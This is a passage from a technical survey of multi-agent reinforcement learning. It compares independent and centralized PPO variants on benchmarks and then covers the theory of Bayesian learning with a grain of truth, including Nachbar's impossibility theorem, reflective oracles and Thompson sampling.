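In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested it on 16 maps from a standard set of StarCraft battles. IPPO beat QMIX, the value factorization method, on three difficult maps. On a map called "corridor", IPPO won 80% of battles, while MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic receives the global state, won none. On another map, where six hydralisks fight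 eight zealots, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO about 9%.

The MAPPO figures came from another group's paper, though Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that full-state critics substantially lowered their own agents' performance on several hard maps. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) later reported much better results for MAPPO. The table shows that paper's median win rates, in percent, over six runs.

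| StarCraft map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 93.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

The critic's input was probably one reason for the difference. StarCraft's global state omits details that matter to an individual unit, such as which actions it can take. Yu and colleagues found that critics given only this state did worse on the harder maps, and critics given a list of every agent's observations did badly on maps with many agents. Their best critics combined the global state with the agent's own observation. The earlier results therefore reflect how those centralized critics were built more than the effects of centralization in general.

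IPPO stayed close to MAPPO on most maps but fell well behind in the largest battle. It also fell behind as players were added in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. MAPPO led by about 0.5 points with three players, 1.1 with four and 2.3 with five. With five players, IPPO's average of 20.75 was also below the 21.28 of value-decomposition networks. Unlike IPPO's critic, MAPPO's critic received the agent's own cards as input during training.

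Yu and colleagues also tested PPO in simulated football, where every agent could see the whole state, so IPPO and MAPPO were the same algorithm. PPO beat QMIX in all six scenarios. In one with three attackers, its success rate was 88%, compared with 8% for QMIX.

### Where independent learners fall behind

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) is a wider comparison, covering nine algorithms and 25 tasks. The table gives the highest average reward that four of the algorithms reached during training. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

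| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | Independent Q-learning | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 20.22 | 21.16 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 19.78 | 27.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 17.97 | 17.14 | 15.72 | 16.45 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 13.69 | 18.40 |
| StarCraft, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 19.36 | 18.17 | 21.15 | 16.04 |
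| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Climbing game, 25 rounds | 175 | 175 | 195 | 175 |

In the warehouse, robots fetch shelves and receive a reward only for a completed delivery. Each robot observes only the three-by-three area around it. MAPPO far outperformed IPPO only with four robots, which can block each other in the narrow passages, as two rarely do. MAPPO's critic, like the state-value critics in the COMA experiments, does not receive the agents' actions, so MAPPO's advantage probably comes from the critic's wider view of the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues found that centralized and independent actor-critic methods earned similar rewards in fully observable tasks, where a centralized critic has no extra information.

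They attribute some of independent Q-learning's poor results to stale replay. The warehouse results only partly fit this explanation. QMIX, which also trains from a replay buffer but uses centralized information, did no better. Rewards in the warehouse are rare, which may make any value estimate hard to learn. The methods without replay also trained for 40 million steps instead of 4 million, to compensate for using each sample less. In the battle between stalkers and zealots, independent Q-learning scored highest of all nine algorithms.

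The comparison also depends on tuning. Papoudakis and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings on one StarCraft map and used them on all the others. They found IPPO far behind MAPPO on the MMM2 map, but Yu and colleagues reported win rates there of 86.7% for IPPO and 90.6% for MAPPO.

In the climbing game, a total of 175 over 25 rounds is 7 per round, the reward for "both b". Deep reinforcement learning, with or without a centralized critic, therefore usually converged to "both b", as Claus and Boutilier's simple learners did in 1998. Independent Q-learning averaged 195 over five runs, which is what one run at "both a" and four at "both b" would produce. In the penalty game, with penalties of −25 or worse, all nine algorithms converged to the safe reward of about 2 per round.

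Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, extended the comparison to competitive games, using default settings for every algorithm:

- In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, independent deep Q-networks did better than QMIX and COMA, and MAPPO did best. The two players cannot block each other and hardly need to coordinate.
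- In a task where each agent knows only its partner's destination, independent learners did worse than centralized ones unless they had memory. A Q-network with memory matched the centralized methods.
- In Pong, independent deep Q-networks won more than half of their games, while MAPPO and MADDPG did not. The only better player was a Q-network that also modeled its opponent.
- When three slow predators chased a faster prey, independent Q-learning produced a prey that was good at escaping and predators that failed to work together. MADDPG's predators did only slightly better. MAPPO's predators learned to trap the prey, and the rewards of the two sides then kept rising and falling as each adapted to the other.

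Lee and colleagues attribute MAPPO's result in Space Invaders to a critic that receives the joint action. In the algorithm that Yu and colleagues describe, however, the critic estimates the value of a state and does not receive actions. Access to every agent's actions is also not always enough, since MADDPG's critic has it and the agents in the predator task still did not learn to cooperate.

### Small policy steps

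Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that independent PPO does so well in a changing environment because clipping protects learners from some of the effects of nonstationarity. When they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, performance was poor on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not restore performance, so clipping does not help merely by slowing learning.

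Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with MAPPO. On difficult StarCraft maps, fifteen passes over each batch led to worse policies than five or ten. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 slowed learning on some maps but gave consistently high final results, while values of 0.2 and above often gave worse ones. They hypothesize that small updates help by limiting how much each agent's environment changes.

Each agent clips only its own policy, so the changes can compound. If nine teammates each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes $1.2^9$, or about 5.2, times as likely. With a limit of 1.05 per agent, it becomes only about 1.6 times as likely. With 26 teammates, the joint action becomes about 114 times as likely at a limit of 1.2 and about 2.2 times as likely at 1.03. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) therefore recommends setting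 $\epsilon$, where the limit is $1+\epsilon$, between 0.03 and 0.08 for maps with many agents. In its StarCraft experiments, limiting the change in the joint policy worked better than limiting each agent separately, even in large teams.

This evidence is consistent with the nonstationarity explanation but does not rule out others. PPO was designed for single agents, and its clipping can stabilize learning even without other learners. The experiments changed every agent's step size together. A clearer test would fix one agent's step size and vary only its teammates'.

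Small steps keep each batch of data nearly up to date, but they also cannot change the outcome that learning leads to. In the benchmark results, agents that all move slowly still reach "both b" in the climbing game. The methods proven to converge in zero-sum games need some quantities to change more slowly than others, whereas PPO's clipping slows every agent equally.

### Shared networks

Most of these "independent" learners share a neural network, which Tan's hunters and Claus and Boutilier's agents did not always do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one network for all their actors and another for all their critics, and Yu and colleagues shared parameters in every task where the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions. Each agent still acts on its own observations, but every update uses the whole team's experience.

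Sharing network parameters makes the agents change together, which could make their behavior easier to coordinate. It also gives the network more data, since ten agents provide ten sets of observations per episode instead of one. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing raised average rewards in every type of environment except the matrix games, although the differences did not seem to be significant. The gains tended to be larger where rewards were rarer, which suggests that the extra data mattered.

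Sharing a policy is a disadvantage when agents need to behave differently. Suppose ten agents receive a reward only if five particular agents go left and the other five go right. If all ten use the same policy and have the same observations, the best they can do is choose at random, which succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) describes a similar result, in which the loss from sharing grows exponentially with the number of agents.

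Giving the network a label for each agent solves the problem in principle. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that agents sharing a network can converge to optimal policies with such labels. In Lee and colleagues' Pong experiments, all but one of the algorithms struggled without labels because nothing in the network's input identified the paddle it was controlling. Even with labels, one network may not learn several different roles well. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, found that the effect of sharing depends strongly on the environment and can be harmful. They proposed grouping agents by their abilities and goals and sharing only within each group.

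Developers still use parameter sharing to deal with nonstationarity. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) trains five game characters with one policy network and a label for each. It presents this as a less demanding alternative to separate policies in a game too fast for full communication. The characters also face a rotating set of opponent types during training so that they do not adapt to only one.

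Parameter sharing does not remove nonstationarity and is not necessary for success. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of their independent predators to the lack of sharing, but the predators trained with MAPPO also had separate networks and still learned to cooperate.

### Tasks that require little coordination

Independent learners may also do well because many benchmarks are easier than they appear. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that IPPO can still suffer from relative overgeneralization, the error that leads agents to avoid "both a" in the climbing game. IPPO failed in a stag hunt where agents are penalized for trying to catch the prey without enough help. StarCraft did not seem to cause this problem, and the researchers suggest that agents in a battle can break a difficult joint decision into a series of easier ones.

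Tessera and colleagues' prediction game supports this explanation. Agents trained together with independent PPO and separate networks settled on conventions and hardly needed their observations. When partners with fixed policies replaced their training partners, agents that could see did about as badly as blind ones, because they had not learned to use their observations. Some of the drop in their scores may simply reflect the shared reward, which also counts the new partners' predictions.

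Tessera and colleagues checked how much the original agents used their observations by measuring mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. The agents' actions had little mutual information with either their observations or their memory. The mutual information was much higher for agents trained from the start with fixed partners.

A convention also makes the environment more stable. Once all the agents have settled on a simple pattern, their policies barely change, so each can treat the others as fixed and independent learning works. The agents lose this stability when they meet partners who follow another pattern or keep adapting.

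Tessera and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in three established benchmarks:

- In two-player Hanabi, agents used their observations heavily, but networks without memory scored almost as well as networks with it. The observations included every discarded card, which may have reduced the need to remember.
- In MABrax, where several agents each control part of a robot's body, networks without memory did better. Blind agents still earned substantial rewards in some tasks.
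- In SMAX, a faster simulation of StarCraft-style battles, networks with memory did much better. The version they used has random starting positions, which its designers introduced because agents could win many of the original battles by following a fixed sequence of actions.

The SMAX result shows that independent PPO can learn to use history when a task rewards it. But these benchmarks tested agents with the partners they had trained with, so a high score does not show that an agent can cope with a new partner or one that is still learning.

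## Beliefs that include the other learners: the grain of truth

Most of the learners in the previous sections either ignore the other agents or treat their current behavior as fixed. Game theorists have also studied players that start with explicit beliefs about how the others might behave and revise them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs allow for how the others learn, changes in the others' behavior need not cause trouble. Such beliefs are hard to construct because the others also choose their behavior based on their own beliefs.

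In this literature, a strategy is a rule that gives a player's action probabilities after every possible history of play. A Q-learner together with its update rule is therefore a single strategy, even though its policy changes from round to round.

### Learning to predict another learner

A Bayesian player begins with a prior, which gives a weight to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability of the opponent's move under that strategy, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A Bayes-optimal player chooses actions to maximize its expected discounted payoff under these beliefs. The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using.

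In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat the same one-state game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. If all players are Bayes-optimal and every prior contains a grain of truth, their predictions of future play become accurate. For any $\epsilon$ above zero, the players eventually play almost as they would in some $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy.

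A standard argument shows why the predictions become accurate. Let $\pi$ be the opponent's true strategy, $w$ its prior weight, and $\xi$ the player's overall prediction, which is the weighted average of all the strategies in the prior. Because $\pi$ is part of that average, $\xi$ gives every sequence of moves at least $w$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. It follows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[D_t] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(a_{1:T})}{\xi(a_{1:T})}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

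where $a_{1:T}$ is the opponent's first $T$ moves and $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in round $t$, a measure of the gap between the true and the predicted action probabilities. The total error has the same limit however long the game lasts. If the true strategy has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about 6.9. With two actions, $D_t$ is at least twice the square of the error in the predicted probability, so on average the prediction will be off by more than 10 percentage points in at most about 345 rounds.

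This argument does not require the opponent to be stationary or Markovian. The opponent's moves can depend on the whole history, including the player's own past actions, as a Q-learner's do. The player is learning which fixed rule the opponent uses to choose its moves from that history.

Once the predictions are accurate, each player chooses a best response to nearly correct beliefs about how play will continue. It may still be wrong about what would happen if it took an action it never takes. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that Kalai and Lehrer handled this by constructing an equilibrium that produces nearly the same play but makes those untested beliefs correct.

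### A class that contains its own best responses

The theorem assumes a grain of truth but does not show how to obtain one. A natural approach is to choose a class of plausible strategies and give each one positive weight in the prior. This works if the class also contains the players' best responses, because each player's prior then gives positive weight to the other's actual strategy.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each round $t$, the class contains the strategy "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". It also contains the strategy that never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best response is one of them:

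1. After either player has defected, the other will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too.
2. Before that, both players have always cooperated, so a player only has to decide when to stop.

Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects) and the discount factor is 0.9. A player is sure that the other will cooperate in this round, but thinks the other will defect in the next round with probability $h$ and otherwise never defect first. Defecting now is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. Cooperating until the other defects is worth $30 - 18.9h$, which is more than 14 if $h$ is below about 85%. Waiting a round before defecting is never the best choice here.

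If both players are Bayes-optimal with priors that cover the class, they either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game.

Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, destroys the property. Suppose the player thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will defect next round and a 20% chance that it is playing tit-for-tat. The player does best to defect now, cooperate once while the other retaliates, and then defect again while watching whether the other cooperates. If it does, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player can cooperate from then on. This plan is worth about 16.2, while the best strategy in the enlarged class is worth 14.9. But no strategy in the class defects first and later cooperates, so a player with these beliefs will do something that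 the other's prior rules out.

### Why larger classes fail

Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than anything in its environment. In Nachbar's example from matching pennies, each player assigns positive probability to only three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round.

None of the three strategies is a best response to these beliefs. The matcher should copy whatever the mismatcher showed in the first round, since the mismatcher may always show that side, and if the mismatcher is tossing a coin, the matcher loses nothing by copying. The mismatcher should likewise show the opposite of the matcher's first move. Suppose the matcher starts with heads and the mismatcher with tails. From the second round on, both show tails, and the matcher wins every time. After the second round, the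 mismatcher has seen both heads and tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it is certain that the matcher is tossing a coin. It therefore has no reason to switch to heads, even though the matcher shows tails in every round after the first.

Fictitious play has the same flaw. Nachbar points out that in matching pennies, it is equivalent to Bayesian learning by a player who believes that the opponent shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each player comes to believe that the other is randomizing equally, although typically neither is randomizing at all.

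Adding more complicated strategies to the prior does not solve the problem. If the prior covers every strategy that remembers the last ten rounds, the best response has to track which of them fits the evidence, which takes more than ten rounds of memory. The same happens if the prior covers every strategy that a computer program can carry out, because no program can then compute the best response.

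Including every possible strategy in the prior fails for a different reason. For any method of predicting the next move, there is an opponent that plays tails whenever the method gives heads a probability above one half, and plays heads otherwise. The method's predicted probability is then off by at least 50 percentage points in every round, so no prior can learn to predict every strategy.

#### Nachbar's theorem

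Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a general version of this result, extending the earlier paper to players who randomize and who only approximately optimize. For many two-player games, no beliefs and no sets of strategies satisfy all of these conditions:

- Learnability: when both players use strategies from the sets, their predictions of each other's next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
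- Consistency: each player's set contains a strategy that comes as close as desired to a best response to the player's beliefs.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Caution and symmetry: if one player's set contains a deterministic strategy, the other's contains simple variants of it, such as "show the opposite of what that strategy would show".

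Nachbar treats the last two as parts of one condition. The usual limits on complexity, such as a maximum memory or the requirement that a program can carry out the strategy, each produce sets that satisfy both.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, it works as follows:

1. Take any deterministic strategy for the matcher. Its evil twin is a strategy for the mismatcher that works out what the matcher's strategy will show next and shows the opposite.
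2. If the matcher learned to predict its evil twin, it would expect to lose 1 every round. It could get an average of zero by tossing a coin, so its strategy would not be a best response.
3. By caution and symmetry, the evil twin is in the mismatcher's set. By learnability, the matcher would learn to predict it. So no deterministic strategy in the matcher's set is a best response.
4. If a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that picks from the same actions, because a player randomizes only between actions it considers equally good. By purity, the set contains such a deterministic strategy, which step 3 rules out.

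The theorem covers impatient players in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. It covers players with any degree of patience if the payoff they can guarantee with a single fixed action is lower than what they can get by responding to the opponent strategy that is worst for them. In matching pennies these payoffs are −1 and 0. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant.

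In the published version of the earlier paper (1997), Nachbar writes that when players optimize with such diverse beliefs, each chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar concludes that players who both optimize and predict well must have been partly in equilibrium before they started learning.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that convergence requires players to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy in the set. This weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. In step 3, the evil twin would then matter only if a rational opponent might play it. A rational opponent might do so in matching pennies, where the mismatcher wants to show the opposite of the matcher's coin, but in a coordination game, playing the evil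 twin also hurts the player who uses it.

### Payoffs that never balance exactly

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a different impossibility result that puts no conditions on the players' priors. The players need not be Bayesian and may use any method of prediction based on the actions they observe, as long as they choose optimally given their predictions.

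In Foster and Young's example, two players play matching pennies for prizes such as an ice cream, a milkshake or a bag of chips. Neither knows exactly how much the other values each prize. To model this, Foster and Young add a small random amount to every payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. The amounts are drawn from a continuous distribution over a narrow range.

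The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round:

1. A rational player randomizes only if its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. If the matcher earns 1.02 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise, it must expect heads with a probability of exactly $2/4.02$, or about 49.75%.
2. After a given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the player can have only finitely many predictions. The probability that a payoff drawn from a continuous range makes any of them balance exactly is zero.
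3. Both players therefore choose a definite side in every round. If both predicted this correctly, one of them would see that it was about to lose and would switch. So in every round at least one of them is making a bad prediction.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyze, because they might settle into predictable patterns of rewards and punishments. Foster and Young showed that if such players predicted well, both would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. This again requires an exact balance that has probability zero. Their theorem covers small perturbations of any two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. With probability 1, some player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

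The theorem is about what the players themselves can predict. An outside observer might still see heads and tails about as often as in equilibrium, as happens with fictitious play in matching pennies.

### An oracle for programs that ask about themselves

Leike and colleagues constructed a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. The class includes every strategy a computer program can carry out, and the construction works for any game a program can simulate. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues later filled gaps in the proofs and extended the construction.

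The class depends on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions about programs that use random numbers and output 0 or 1. A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The programs may consult the oracle too. Its answers follow these rules:

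$$O(T, x, p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Pr(T \text{ outputs } 1) > p \\ 0 & \text{if } \Pr(T \text{ outputs } 0) > 1 - p \\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last line applies when the probability is exactly $p$. It can also apply when the program might run forever without an output, and the oracle then divides the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any proportion.

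Without the last line, a program could make the oracle contradict itself. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with a probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. If it instead answers 1 with probability $r$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. The rules allow a random answer only when this probability is one half, so $r$ must be one half. The program is in effect playing matching pennies against the oracle, and the oracle has to randomize for the same reason that the players do in equilibrium.

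#### Why the class contains its own best responses

The class consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. With two actions, the argument that it contains a best response to its own prior has the following steps:

1. Every program defines a strategy, because the oracle fills in the missing probability for programs that might not halt. Listing all the programs therefore lists all the strategies. Without the oracle this would be impossible, since no program can pick out exactly those programs that always halt.
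2. A program can find any strategy's action probabilities by asking the oracle about different values of $p$ and narrowing down the point at which the answer changes. It can therefore also calculate a weighted average of all the strategies, so the player's overall prediction belongs to the class.
3. Given this prediction, a program can estimate the value of each action as precisely as necessary by planning far enough ahead, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible.
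4. It still has to choose the better action, and estimates alone can never show that two values are exactly equal. So the program constructs another program that outputs 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2}(V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1)$, where values lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If heads is worth 0.62 and tails 0.58, the probability is 0.52 and the program shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, and either action is optimal.

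The best response is therefore a strategy in the class. If every player's prior gives positive weight to every strategy in the class, each player gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, even though the others are reasoning about that player in the same way.

Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that convergence in known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of strategies it requires. They do both, and they show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed they do. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up showing each side about half the time. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that response may not belong to the class.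 Strategies in the class break ties with the oracle's random answers.

### How the class avoids the impossibility results

The class satisfies learnability, consistency, and caution and symmetry, but not purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues use a strategy that, in round $t$, uses the oracle to find which action the $t$-th program on the list is more likely to take, and then takes the other action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, and the new strategy is certain to act differently from it in the round that matches its position. So no deterministic strategy in the class always picks an action that the new strategy might take. Step 4 of the evil twin argument therefore fails, and a randomizing strategy can be a best response in the class even if no deterministic one is.

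Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Programs can specify only countably many payoffs, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. The oracle also affects the players' predictions, because it determines how programs that might not halt are completed. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this influence is enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

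The restriction to payoffs that a program can specify is mild for artificial agents, whose rewards come from programs anyway. A more serious assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers where the rules don't determine one. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify, although they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Sharing an oracle coordinates the players before play begins, as Nachbar's conclusion would suggest, and it fits Hart and Mas-Colell's half-serious "conservation law" for uncoupled learning.

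### Answers that are right only in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the correct answer. The program's output doesn't show how close the current guess is.

Their program searches through partial oracles:

1. Put all possible questions in a list. At level $k$, a partial oracle answers only the first $k$ questions, and the probability of each answer is a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
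2. Check whether it follows the rules, as far as anyone can tell by running each program for $k$ steps.
3. If it does, look for a partial oracle at the next level that refines its answers and also passes the check. If none exists, go back and try another.

Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The search's answers at each level therefore eventually stop changing, and together they converge to a reflective oracle. But a choice that has lasted for a billion steps may still fail when a program that seemed to run forever produces an output.

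The strategies built on this oracle are limit-computable too, so programs can approximate them arbitrarily closely, as both papers note. This is of little practical use, because an agent has to act in each round on its current guess without knowing whether it is accurate, and the convergence theorems are about agents that follow the exact strategies. The search is also enormous, with more than $10^{30}$ possible partial oracles already at level 10, when the oracle can answer only ten questions. The construction shows that mutually consistent beliefs are possible, but it does not provide a learning algorithm that anyone could run.

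### When the players do not know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs, but reinforcement learners usually have to discover what their actions lead to, so a grain of truth is not enough for them.

Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The players do not know the rules, or even that they have an opponent. The matcher repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern, but both keep repeating their own.

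They do so because of what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to environments where departing from a particular strategy leads to zero reward forever. Suppose the mismatcher believes there is a 99.9% chance that showing tails even once would lead to zero reward forever. Showing tails is then worth at most 0.001 to it, less than the average of one third it earns now. It therefore never shows tails and never learns that this belief is false. Its prior contains a grain of truth, and it accurately predicts what happens when it shows heads.

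If the players knew the game, this could not happen. The mismatcher would know that tossing a coin wins half the time against any opponent, so it would not accept winning only a third of the time.

Thompson sampling solves the problem by making the player explore. The player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a period as if that environment were the true one. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Each period lasts until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 10%, for example, a period lasts 22 steps. The fraction shrinks over time, so the periods become longer.

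In the example, a mismatcher using Thompson sampling would draw a harmless environment about once in 1,000 draws. Eventually it would draw one in which showing tails gives the higher payoff, show tails, and learn that nothing terrible happens.

Leike and colleagues proved that players converge to equilibrium in any computable game if they all use Thompson sampling over the class of environments that programs with a shared reflective oracle can simulate. That is, for every $\epsilon$ above zero, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\epsilon$ of a best response approaches 1. The players see only their own actions, observations and rewards, so they have no more information than independent learners. But the players' prior covers environments that contain other learners like themselves, whereas Q-learning assumes a stationary environment.

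The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes, and its standard of optimality compares each player only with the best it could still do from its current position. If the danger is real, a player using Thompson sampling may well trigger it and then receive nothing forever. Its behavior would still be optimal by the theorem's standard, because no other strategy could do better from that point on.

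## Is nonstationarity a missing grain of truth?

The contrast between Thompson sampling and Q-learning suggests that an independent learner fails because its assumptions rule out the kind of agent it faces. Nonstationarity would then be the practical form of a missing grain of truth. The argument runs as follows:

1. An independent learner acts as if its environment were a stationary Markov decision process.
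2. A co-learner makes that assumption false.
3. Learning fails because the assumption excludes the co-learner's behavior.
4. Remedies work by letting the learner represent the other agents.

### The best case for the argument

The formal definitions fit together well because both combine the game and the other players' strategies into a single environment. Wyeth and colleagues state the grain-of-truth condition for this environment, while an independent learner assumes that it is stationary and Markovian.

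*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) gives the strongest support for the argument. It distinguishes retrospective learning, which improves a policy's performance on past data, from prospective learning, which improves it for a predicted future. Q-learning is retrospective. In matching pennies, a Q-learning matcher keeps showing heads until enough losses accumulate, whereas a prospective matcher could predict that the mismatcher is about to abandon heads, and could switch to tails first.

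Such predictions have to cover agents that are also predicting the learner. Meulemans and colleagues therefore study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent has a prior over "universes", each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, including how they all learn. As with Kalai and Lehrer's players, the agent's predictions become accurate if its prior gives positive weight to the true universe, even when that universe is neither stationary nor Markovian.

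Meulemans and colleagues also proved a convergence result for repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. If the agents have a grain of truth, start out uncertain about their own actions and choose optimally under their beliefs, they eventually come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent follows the policy that is best under its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, because an agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose.

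These theorems assume a grain of truth instead of stationarity, which fits the argument. But they show only that a grain of truth is sufficient for accurate prediction, not that independent learners fail because they lack one.

Meulemans and colleagues see a partial resemblance between their agents and foundation models, large models trained to predict sequences that can include both actions and observations. But developers usually use the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy, which they then train with retrospective reinforcement learning. Even an agent that plans with a learned model can remain retrospective if the model fits recent data too closely. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation of their agents to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

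### Can a learner without a prior exclude anything?

Q-learning stores a table of values and has no prior, so it cannot assign zero probability to a co-learner. A defender of the argument can reply that it behaves as if it had a prior. The clearest example of a learning rule that behaves this way is fictitious play, where a player responds to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions.

Suppose the matcher believes that the mismatcher shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability $q$. Let its prior over $q$ be a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}$. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, Bayes' rule gives

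$$\Pr(\text{heads next}) = \frac{a + h}{a + b + h + t}$$

This is the observed frequency of heads, with $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails added at the start. A player that responds optimally to this prediction in each round is therefore using fictitious play. With $a = b = 1$, eight heads and two tails give a prediction of 75%, so the matcher shows heads. The order of the moves doesn't affect the prediction, so ten heads followed by ten tails give 50%, just as twenty alternating moves do, although a learning opponent might well produce the first pattern as its strategy changes.

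Q-learning has a similar interpretation in games with one state. With a step size of $1/n$, each estimate is the average of past rewards. A Bayesian would make the same estimate if it believed that rewards varied normally around a fixed mean and initially knew nothing about that mean.

A constant step size $\alpha$ corresponds to a different belief, in which the mean takes a small random step between one try of the action and the next. In the long run, the Bayesian estimate follows the Q-learning update if

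$$\frac{\text{variance of each step in the mean}}{\text{variance of the noise in each reward}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ the ratio is about 0.011, so a typical step in the mean is about a tenth as large as the noise. A constant step size fits a drifting environment better than a stationary one, so the claim that independent learners act as if their environment were stationary is too broad. But both beliefs leave out the possibility that rewards change in response to the learner's own actions.

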